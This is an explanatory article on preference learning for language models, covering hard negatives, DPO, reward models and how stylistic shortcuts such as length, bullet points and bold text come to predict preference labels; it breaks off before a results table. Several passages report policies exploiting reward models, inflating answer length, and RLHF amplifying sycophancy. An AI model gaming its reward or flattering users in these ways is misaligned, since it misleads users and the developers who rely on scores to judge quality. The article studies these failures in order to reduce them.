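# Hard negatives in preference learning and the problem of stylistic shortcuts

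## Preference pairs, reward models and shortcuts

Preference learning trains a language model using comparisons between answers. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to give the answer a user would want, and for most requests nobody can write down a single correct answer to train on. Picking the better of two answers is much easier. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 may still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. Developers therefore collect many such choices and train on them.

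The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other labelled rejected (also called the negative). For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response might be "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city in the Australian Capital Territory." One possible negative is a sloppy reply such as "idk, australia has great beaches tho". Another is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a harbour city in New South Wales", which is wrong but as polished as the Canberra sentence. The Sydney sentence is a hard negative, meaning a rejected response that is wrong or worse but difficult to tell from a good one (researchers measure that difficulty in several ways). The label is correct with either negative, but a model needs more knowledge to reproduce it when the negative is the Sydney sentence.

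### Where the pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic recipe. Developers first fine-tune a model on good demonstrations. They then sample two answers from it for each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers can also supply the labels.

Much of today's preference data takes less human work to produce. Other language models often write both responses and another ranks them, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also studies a cheaper recipe without a judge, in which a larger model writes every chosen response, a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, and model size serves as a proxy for quality. Each recipe determines how chosen and rejected responses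 differ, usually without anyone intending it. Because of the form of the loss function, training can learn only from those differences.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs that number. To train it on preference pairs they need a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Writing r for the score, it puts the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response at

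P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability near 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra sentence 2.0 and the Sydney sentence 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which means raising the Canberra sentence's score relative to the Sydney sentence's.

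Adding 10 to both scores gives the Canberra sentence 12.0 and the Sydney sentence 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The same holds for any constant c, because (r(chosen) + c) − (r(rejected) + c) = r(chosen) − r(rejected), and c can be different for every prompt. A reward model could therefore give 12 to a poor answer about Australia and 2 to an excellent one about Peru without increasing the loss. The score ranks answers to the same prompt and has no meaning as an absolute grade. Any part of the score that is the same for both responses also cancels out of the loss for that pair.

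### From scores to a trained policy

The reward model is a means to an end. What developers want to improve is the policy, the language model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, holds the policy near a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution to this problem in closed form. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy π satisfies

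π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score sits inside an exponential, so small advantages grow. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, one scores 0.5 more than the other, and β is 0.1, the ideal policy will produce the better-scoring answer e^5 times as often, or about 148 times. That is as true of half a point earned by tidy formatting as of half a point earned by being right.

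Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by running the formula backwards. Solving it for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one score from the other. The remaining term, β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, is the implicit reward. DPO substitutes it for r in the loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the reinforcement learning loop with what amounts to a classification loss.

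The implicit reward measures how much the policy's likelihood of giving an answer has changed from the reference model's, not how high that likelihood is. Suppose the reference model gives the Sydney sentence four times the probability of the Canberra sentence, and training reduces this to twice. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward is now higher for Canberra by 0.1 × log 2, about 0.07, so the pair counts as correctly ranked under DPO, even though the policy will still write the Sydney sentence twice as often as the Canberra one.

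Many of the experiments on hard negatives use DPO for training. Curci and colleagues explain that DPO remains in wide use because it takes less compute than methods that generate fresh answers during training, works on tasks where no program can check the answer, and gives a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than fine-tuning on demonstrations alone.

### Stylistic shortcuts

Neither loss specifies why the chosen response should score higher, so a model can lower the loss using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. This problem predates language models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on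 a beach, because grass had been a good enough predictor of "cow". They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but failed when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. As they note, the training data gave the network no way to infer which of the two rules was intended.

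The counterpart in preference pairs is the stylistic shortcut, a feature such as length, formatting or tone that predicts the label in training but does not make a response better. Bullet points are harmless if chosen and rejected responses are equally likely to use them, because they then don't predict the label. Curci and colleagues formalize this by requiring that a classifier that sees only the stylistic feature should guess the label no better than chance. A feature that improves the answer is not a shortcut either, however superficial it looks. Numbered steps help in a recipe but add nothing to a one-sentence answer about a capital city, so someone has to decide which features count as style for each task.

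A shortcut can stay invisible for as long as the test data resemble the training data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, who count wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (siding with the user whatever the facts) among the shortcuts of reward models, describe the symptom as a sharp fall in ranking accuracy once the feature stops going together with the label. The benchmark RM-Bench looks for that fall on purpose. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, a language model rewrites each correct and each incorrect response into plainer versions, so that every response exists as a short text, a detailed plain text and a detailed text with Markdown formatting. On the benchmark's "easy" pairs the correct response is the longer or more formatted one, and on its "hard" pairs the incorrect response is. A reward model that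 leans on style does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. ("Hard" here means that style points the wrong way. In the Canberra–Sydney pair, style points nowhere.)

### What happens when a policy trains against the score

A reward model that favours long answers ranks some texts wrongly, and when developers train a policy against its scores, the policy learns to write longer answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when this kind of shift occurs for the ideal policy given above. Training makes a trait that a response either has or lacks more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, those with the trait have a higher average exponentiated reward than those without it. This can happen even if the trait does not cause the higher reward. The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model shows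 the trait, with less room for change if it almost never or almost always does. The paper applies the result to sycophancy, but the proof also covers length and formatting.

The effect is easiest to see with length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains that RLHF delivered at the time. The problem persists with newer reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B against a recent reward model and found that its average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Its score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, but the gain did not require longer answers. When they scaled the reward down for answers that were long relative to others for the same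 prompt, the model scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. Under the unscaled reward, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Knowing about the bias beforehand may not be enough to prevent it. The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that its reward models, language models that judge answers, preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed once training began, so the company monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward models whenever the policy started to exploit them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO shows similar length shortcuts when training runs for longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

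A reward can favor a very specific stylistic feature. OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off.

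### What a model can learn from each pair

In the Canberra example, a reward model can learn to rank the good answer above the sloppy reply in many ways. It could give higher scores for capital letters, full sentences, greater length, or words repeated from the prompt. It could also give higher scores for naming the right city, but a model that has no information about Canberra can still bring the loss on this pair close to zero. Zhao makes the general point that when all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal from the data without learning subtle truthfulness.

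Using the Sydney sentence as the negative removes most of those shortcuts, because the two responses are about the same in length, grammar, tone and relevance, and differ only in the city and the few words describing it. A model could learn from this pair that Canberra is the capital, but it could also learn merely that sentences containing "Sydney" should score lower, which would do harm when somebody asks where the Opera House is. Zhao warns that when the two responses are too similar, labels may become noisy and expensive. A hurried rater who only vaguely remembers Australian geography could easily mark the Sydney sentence as better.

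Reward models can respond to content. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the scores that one reward model, built on Qwen3-32B, gave to answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. Adding the false claim that Rome is also known as the City of Love lowered the score, but so did opening with the harmless words "It is". This suggests that one model can be sensitive to both facts and wording, even on a simple question.

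Polished mistakes like the Sydney one also occur in practice. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) includes a sample from a small DPO-trained model that was asked for the French phrase for "good evening". The model answered, in a well-formed sentence, that "Bonjour" is the standard greeting. It has only a billion parameters and may not have known the right phrase, so the mistake doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut. But a preference for good style would let this kind of answer through. Work on hard negatives has to establish whether training on such answers as negatives, instead of sloppy ones, makes a model rely less on style.

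## What makes a rejected response hard

### Near misses and hard negative mining

The idea that an almost correct example can teach more than an obviously wrong one is much older than preference learning. Winston (1970), in an MIT doctoral thesis titled *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, taught a computer program to recognise simple structures made of toy blocks. For the arch, the program first stored a description of one example, two upright blocks supporting a third, listing the blocks and the relations between them. As Winston explained in an MIT lecture forty years later, the teacher then showed it what he called a near miss, similar blocks without the support relations, and labelled them as not an arch. Because the two descriptions differed only in that kind of relation, the program changed "support" to "must support". Another near miss, in which the uprights touched,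 gave it "must not touch".

A bicycle is not an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could not have worked out which differences mattered. The program's descriptions also left out the blocks' height, material and surface blemishes, so it could not mistake these for the reason something was not an arch. A language model, by contrast, gets the whole text, including every bullet point and exclamation mark, and two responses that differ in one fact usually differ in many other ways.

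Computer vision researchers later found ways to collect near misses automatically, which they called hard negative mining. To improve a pedestrian detector, they could run it on street scenes without pedestrians and add its false alarms to the training data. Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart, adopted the idea. In face recognition, a hard negative for one person's photograph is a photograph of someone else that the network places close to it. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang et al., 2020) recounts that researchers soon found some negatives too hard to be useful and turned to "semi-hard" ones.

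### Five measures of hardness

Researchers in preference learning measure difficulty in at least five ways. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, and y⁻ is the rejected one.

The per-token likelihood is the average log-probability that the policy gives to each token of the rejected response:

ℓ(x, y⁻) = (1/|y⁻|) · Σᵢ log π(yᵢ⁻ | x, y⁻ up to position i − 1),

where |y⁻| is the number of tokens. Each further token lowers the probability of the whole text, so without the division by length, long responses would nearly always count as unlikely. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, give the same formula, times a constant, as the reward in SimPO, a relative of DPO. A high value marks a mistake that the policy might really make. The measure belongs to one policy at one moment, since "Sydney" may tempt a small model and not a large one, and training changes the value.

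The reward gap is

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

and a pair is hard when the gap is small. A gap of 0.1, for instance, puts the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the chosen response at only 52%.

Closeness can also refer to what happens inside a model. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, its representation f, and the distance between two responses is then ‖f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)‖. Robinson and colleagues work with single inputs, such as images or sentences, instead of responses to a prompt. For an input x (the "anchor") they draw each negative x⁻ with probability

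q(x⁻) ∝ e^(h · f(x)·f(x⁻)) · p(x⁻),

and restrict the draw to inputs of a different class. Here p is ordinary random sampling, h is a hardness setting, and f(x)·f(x⁻) is the inner product, which grows as the two representations get closer (they all have the same length). At h = 0 the negatives are random, and as h rises the draws concentrate on the anchor's nearest neighbours. Zou and colleagues consider good representations of whole responses impractical to obtain and use reward scores instead, but NormBT, a modified Bradley-Terry loss, does use representation distance.

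Edit distance needs no model at all. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns one response into the other. For the first i tokens of one response and the first j tokens of the other, it is

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th and j-th tokens match and 1 if they don't, and where d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j.

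Finally, a pair can be hard in the sense that models are slow to learn it. To estimate this, researchers train a model on other pairs and compute its loss on this one:

−log σ(r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻)),

where r′ is the score, or DPO's implicit reward, from a model that never trained on the pair. A held-out loss above log 2, about 0.69, means that the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Selective DPO, a method for filtering preference data, uses this measure.

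### Where the measures disagree

If the Canberra sentence is again the chosen response and edits are counted in words instead of tokens, the Sydney sentence is seven edits away. The one-word answer "Sydney" is fourteen edits away because it shares no word with the chosen response, but a small model could easily give it. The reply "idk, australia has great beaches tho" is also fourteen edits away, if "australia" without its capital letter counts as a different word. By edit distance, a tempting mistake is therefore no harder than an irrelevant remark. Changing "Canberra" to "Cranberry" takes one edit, yet hardly any policy would name Cranberry as the capital of Australia.

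Even per-token likelihood can fail to reflect how absurd that last answer is. Suppose the policy gives "Cranberry" a probability of one in a million, which is a log-probability of about −13.8, where a typical word gets −0.5, and the other words keep their probabilities. The substitution lowers the average log-probability of the fourteen-word sentence by about 0.95. In a 200-word answer, it lowers the average by only 0.07, so the answer as a whole still looks likely.

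Two responses can have a small reward gap and still differ greatly in wording and style. Suppose one response is a long, neatly formatted answer in favour of Melbourne, where Australia's parliament sat until 1927. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores might score it just below the Canberra sentence, because its style makes up for most of the penalty for being wrong. The pair is hard as measured by reward gap, even though a person would notice at once that the two responses look nothing alike.

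The Melbourne pair could have a high held-out loss too, for a similar reason. If the chosen response is the longer one in most of the other pairs, a model trained on them will favor the long answer here as well. The loss would then be high because the pair contradicts that shortcut, even though the geography may not be difficult for the model. But the loss could be just as high if the model hasn't learned the capital or if the pair's labels were swapped.

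The choice of a measure of hardness matters for work on stylistic shortcuts because a small edit distance limits how much the style of two responses can differ, while a high per-token likelihood does not. For example, if a large model wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, the rejected response may contain a mistake the policy is very likely to make and still be recognisable by its formatting.

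### Ambiguous pairs and false negatives

All five measures can also pick out pairs that contain no hard negative. If the rejected response is "Australia's capital city is Canberra", it is a false negative because it is as good as the chosen sentence, yet it may well have a high likelihood and be close to the chosen sentence in reward and representation. In an ambiguous pair, the responses differ in a way that makes reasonable raters disagree about which is better. For example, some people prefer the full sentence to the bare answer "Canberra" because they want the detail, and others don't. If 55% of raters prefer the full sentence, the label correctly records the majority view, but the bare answer still contains no mistake for a model to learn from.

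The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of the chosen and rejected responses apart even when the rejected response is a false negative, meaning it is no worse than the chosen one. If a false negative makes the same claims as the chosen response, the two differ only in wording, so a model can learn to rank them only by their wording. Enough of these pairs could teach the model the stylistic shortcuts that hard negatives are supposed to discourage.

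The risk grows with hardness. Robinson and colleagues expect the inputs closest to the anchor to be especially likely to belong to the anchor's own class. Without class labels, they cannot discard these inputs, so they estimate how much same-class inputs contribute to the loss and subtract it. The correction is approximate, and its errors matter more as h rises, so they leave h adjustable instead of always using the nearest negatives.

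If a language model writes 100 answers to an easy question and 60 of them are right, the answer most similar to the best one is probably also right. Using it as the rejected response because a reward model scored it 0.01 lower would then create a false negative. A dependable way to catch this error is to check the rejected response against something outside the pair, such as an answer key or a knowledgeable rater's judgment.

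### Hard Preference Sampling

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), the method of Zou and colleagues, selects negatives by their reward. It starts from n responses to a prompt, ranked from best to worst. The standard way to train on such a list is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all n responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zou and colleagues object that the later choices train a model to prefer one harmful answer to another that is slightly worse. HPS keeps only the choice of the top response over all the others, and among those others it gives more weight to the ones that score well. The weight of the rejected response yᵢ is

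q(yᵢ) = e^(γ · r_est(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(γ · r_est(x, yⱼ)),

where r_est is a score from an existing reward model and the sum runs over the rejected responses. With y₁ as the top response and r as the implicit reward of the policy in training, the loss is

−log [ e^(r(x, y₁)) / ( e^(r(x, y₁)) + (n − 1) · E[q(y) · e^(r(x, y))] ) ],

where E is an average over rejected responses. To save computation, HPS draws a single rejected response according to q at each step, so a policy actually trains on one pair at a time. This took 64.4 hours of GPU time, against 62.8 for ordinary pairs and 168.4 for full rankings.

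The parameter γ sets how sharply the weights favour high-scoring negatives. Suppose three rejected responses score 1.5, 0.5 and −1. With γ = 1, their weights are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and with γ = 5, the top one gets over 99%. A negative γ favours low-scoring responses instead, and at −5 nearly all the weight goes to the worst one. Zou and colleagues define γ as greater than 1, but in their experiments they raise it from −5 to 5 during training. They therefore tested a schedule that moves from easy negatives to hard ones. Their ablations vary the number of responses and DPO's β but not this schedule, so the effect of the hard negatives alone remains unknown.

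The paper's theoretical case for HPS rests partly on sample complexity, that is, how much data a method needs to get close to the ideal parameters. Zou and colleagues assume that rewards stay between −α₀ and α₀ and change smoothly with the model's d parameters. For m prompts, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the distance from the HPS solution to the ideal one, in a norm that depends on the data, is at most

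C₁ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (m · ζ²)) − (16α₁²ζ − 4α₂) / (m · ζ), where ζ = 1 / (2 + (n − 1)e^(2α₀) + e^(−2α₀)),

and α₁ and α₂ limit the first and second derivatives of the reward. For Plackett-Luce their bound is

C₂ · √(n⁴ · e^(8α₀) · (d + log(1/δ)) / m).

The HPS bound thus scales as n/√m and the Plackett-Luce bound as n²/√m. Constants aside, Plackett-Luce would need 10,000 times as many prompts to reach the same bound with 100 responses per prompt. These are upper limits on the error, so the actual errors could be much closer together. More importantly for hard negatives, γ does not appear in the HPS bound, and the proof holds the sampling method fixed but does not require it to favour hard responses. The advantage comes from dropping the lower part of the ranking, so random negatives would have it too.

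Hardness does enter another of their theorems. As γ grows without limit, the HPS loss approaches the loss against the highest-scoring rejected response alone, and in an idealised version of that case the best parameters are those that maximise

r(x, y₁) − maxⱼ r(x, yⱼ), with j running over the rejected responses.

This is the reward margin between the top response and its closest rival.

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They added 100 machine-written responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. HPS raised the average reward margin by a reported 89% over existing methods. With DPO, the margin rose from 0.349 for ordinary pairs to 2.723. With four other objectives from the same family, it rose by between 0.009 and 0.88. Overlap with the reference answers (the BLEU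 score) and the score from a separate reward model hardly changed. Other tests showed some sign of better answers. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts and gave the HPS model an average of 3.93 out of 5, against 3.82 for DPO on ordinary pairs. A judge model also preferred the HPS model.

The ordinary pairs in this comparison match the best response with the worst, so the result compares HPS with very easy negatives instead of random ones. The margin is also a doubtful measure, since it is a gap between two implicit rewards and can grow simply because the policy has moved further from the reference model. The HPS policy had moved further, with a reported divergence of 11.8 against 8.5. When Zou and colleagues kept the policies closer to the reference model by raising β from 0.1 to 0.25, the two margins were −0.146 and −0.206, and nearly all of HPS's advantage disappeared.

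A reward margin also doesn't measure reliance on style. If the chosen responses in the test data have more headings, a policy can widen its margin by learning to favor headings. Zou and colleagues report a second margin that subtracts 0.01 for every token by which the chosen response is longer. But the subtraction depends only on the two texts, so it lowers every policy's margin on a given pair by the same amount and cannot show which policy relies more on length. Testing for reliance on style would require pairs in which style favors the rejected response, as in the hard pairs of RM-Bench.

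### Reward margin relative to distance

HPS looks for rejected responses whose reward is close to that of the chosen one. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, recommend nearly the opposite on that measure. They want pairs with a large reward gap and little else to tell the responses apart. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

DCRM(y⁺, y⁻) = (σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

In the numerator, r_Δ is the reward gap. In the denominator, e_Δ is the edit distance in tokens, and p_Δ is |log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)|, the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two whole responses. The reward gap is meant to represent the differences a model should learn, and the denominator all the differences present, so the ratio estimates how dense the useful differences are.

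Suppose the Canberra and Sydney sentences have a reward gap of 1.5, seven edits between them and a log-probability gap of 2. Their DCRM is 0.318/10, or about 0.032. If the Canberra sentence is paired with the reply about beaches instead, the reward gap might be 4, with fourteen edits and a log-probability gap of 20, which gives 0.482/35, or about 0.014. The Sydney pair scores more than twice as high despite its smaller reward gap. It could get that score without containing a likely mistake, though, because p_Δ is also small when both responses are equally improbable.

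Huang and Goyal compared three common ways of building preference pairs, using 60,000 prompts and a reward model called ArmoRM. In the first, a single model wrote five responses and the reward model picked the best and worst. In the second, two different models wrote one response each and the reward model labelled them. In the third, the stronger model's response always counted as chosen. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, average DCRM was highest with the first method, in which it wrote both responses itself, and lowest with the third. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which adjusts a judge's verdicts for the length of the answers, followed the same order. It rose from 12.57% to 22.36% with the first method, 14.13% with the second and 13.26% with the third.

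In the fixed-label case, the raw win rate fell from 10.43% to 8.99%. Huang and Goyal examined the ten tokens whose frequency had risen most in the model's answers. Five were parts of emojis, and most of the rest were markers for bold text and bullet points. Several of these tokens were much more common in the chosen training responses than in the rejected ones, so the model had learned a stylistic shortcut. Something similar happened in mathematics, where they paired human-written solutions with rejected solutions from the model itself. The model began to fill its answers with digits and meaningless calculations, and its accuracy on grade-school problems dropped from 23.88% to 18.20%.

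Across a wider set of trained models, the correlation between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability gap. On two other chat benchmarks, the correlation with DCRM was 0.49 and 0.20. DCRM is therefore a moderate predictor, only a little better than the log-probability gap alone.

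Huang and Goyal then used the measure to select data. The usual method pairs the response with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. Their best-of-N² pairing instead considers every pair among the N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. With two source models, it takes one response from each. This raised the length-controlled win rate of LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct from 22.80% to 24.77% when the model's own answers were the source, but the win rate of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat barely changed, from 22.36% to 22.41%.

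The gains look larger with two source models, but there the original data had only one response from each. Part of the improvement comes from having more responses to choose from. A fairer comparison also searches all the pairs but selects by reward gap alone:

| Model trained on pairs from two sources | One response from each | Best reward gap | Best DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 14.13% | 16.20% | 16.82% |
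| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20.01% | 21.72% | 24.53% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 22.36% | 24.41% | 26.14% |

Taking distance into account improved all three models by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. But when Huang and Goyal dropped the reward gap from the formula and chose the most similar pairs, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reached 14.81%, compared with 22.36% with the usual pairing. Two nearly identical responses may not differ in quality, so selecting for similarity alone can fill a dataset with ambiguous pairs and false negatives.

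Even the selected pairs differ far more than Winston's near misses. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct's own answers, best-of-N² pairing reduced the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356, which leaves plenty of room for differences in style. Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between responses in samples of 200 pairs. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and was in the right direction. For the same model, best-of-N² raised the share of desired differences in the training pairs from 43.25% to 44.83%. When they compared the model's answers before and after training, the share was 37.50% with the usual pairing and 38.42% with best-of-N². With samples of 200 pairs, changes this small could easily be due to chance. The list of relevant qualities also includes verbosity, so a model that had learned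 to prefer a certain length could still have scored well.

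## How style comes to predict which response was preferred

A stylistic feature can come to predict the label because labellers like it, or because the models that write the chosen responses use it more than the models that write the rejected ones. When Huang and Goyal always treated the stronger model's response as the chosen one, the policy learned to use more emojis and bold text, although nobody had intended to reward either.

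### What labellers prefer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in several large preference datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, lists appear in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others. In about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, bold text appears in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the others. Preferred answers were also longer on average, at 192 words against 160 when people chose and 325 against 239 when GPT-4 did. Across open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to *Patterning in Practice*, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

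The counts alone don't show that format influenced labellers, because a better model may use more lists and also make fewer mistakes. Labellers who cared only about mistakes would then produce the same gap. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues removed a given feature from responses that had it, left the rest unchanged, and asked several preference models to choose between the versions. Over 200 pairs per feature, with ties counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis about 87% and the one with a list about 76%. They did not test people on these pairs, so it is less clear how much of the human gap comes from a preference for the format itself.

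How labellers are asked to judge responses may also matter. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, and bold text was only slightly more common in the preferred responses (3.2% against 2.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these separately limited the influence of format. They may be right, but bold text was rare throughout this dataset, and the gap for lists (34.5% against 27.9%) was almost as large as in the human data.

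### The accuracy of a style-only guess

Style can predict the label even without labellers. In the judge-free recipe that Curci and colleagues study, any habit that differs between the larger and smaller models also separates chosen from rejected responses.

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses that have it and p_r the share of rejected ones. Now imagine a classifier that sees only this feature. It picks the response with the list, and if both or neither have one, it flips a coin. Its accuracy is

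Acc = P(only the chosen response has it) + ½ · P(both or neither have it).

Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently of each other, which gives

Acc = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ · [p_c · p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½ · (p_c − p_r).

If the rejected responses have more lists, the classifier can pick the response without one instead. The general result is therefore

Acc = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|,

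or one half plus half the gap in how often the two models show the feature.

Suppose the larger model's response is always the chosen one, and that the larger model uses lists in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Only the chosen response has a list in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. A classifier that checks only for lists, and picks the response that has one, is right in the first case and wrong in the second. In the remaining 34% of pairs it guesses and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 63% + 17% = 80%.

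The formula does not need the independence assumption. It requires only that the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, equals p_c − p_r, which is always true. The formula therefore also applies to data with human or AI labels. In the Chatbot Arena data, a classifier that always picked the response with a list would be right 53.6% of the time, and in the AlpacaEval data, one that always picked the response with bold text would be right 63.0% of the time. Each of these classifiers uses a single feature, but a model in training can combine many.

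Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not close the gap, because it comes from the models' habits and not from chance. Style can also predict preference when the overall gap is zero. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and chat prompts, both models use lists half the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50%. Yet favouring lists is 80% accurate on maths prompts, as is favouring answers without lists on chat prompts. A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn both rules.

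### One generator, or many

If the same model writes both responses under the same instructions and nothing about the feature affects the labels, then p_c = p_r and the accuracy is 50%. This is a good reason to take both responses from one model, as in the first of Huang and Goyal's three methods. The accuracy can still differ from 50% if style and quality are correlated within that model's responses. Suppose the model uses a list in half its answers to a question, perhaps when it works through the problem in steps, and is right 70% of the time with a list and 50% of the time without one. Then 58% of its right answers have a list, compared with 37.5% of its wrong answers. If right answers are paired with wrong ones, picking the list gives an accuracy of about 60%, even though every label is correct. A labeller who likes lists would also make p_c higher than p_r.

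Drawing responses from many models is another way to shrink the gap. Each pair of models then has its own gap, some positive and some negative, and the accuracy over the whole dataset depends on the average of these gaps. Curci and colleagues prove that this average is zero if the labels depend only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. They note, however, that stronger models may tend to write longer answers, in which case length still predicts the label no matter how many models contribute.

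Even if preferred and rejected responses did not differ on average in any single stylistic feature, knowing which model wrote each response could still help predict the preference. If strong models' responses always beat those of weak models, a reward model that can identify the writer from a combination of features can recover every label.

### Training on two models' responses

Curci and colleagues started from an existing preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. They kept its prompts but replaced its responses with those of one larger and one smaller model, trying five such pairs of models. In the original data, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one 55% of the time. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, and the median difference over all response pairs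 was 510 characters. With two Gemma 2 models, the chosen response was longer 87% of the time.

Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such bias, since the chosen response was longer in only 48% and 44% of cases, but the chosen and rejected responses still differed in style. Using prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Curci and colleagues recorded eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses from these features alone. It reached an AUROC of 83% on responses from one OLMo 2 pair. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one, so 50% is chance. On a second pair of models, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be, it reached 100%.

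They then trained several small models with DPO. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following, in percentage points:

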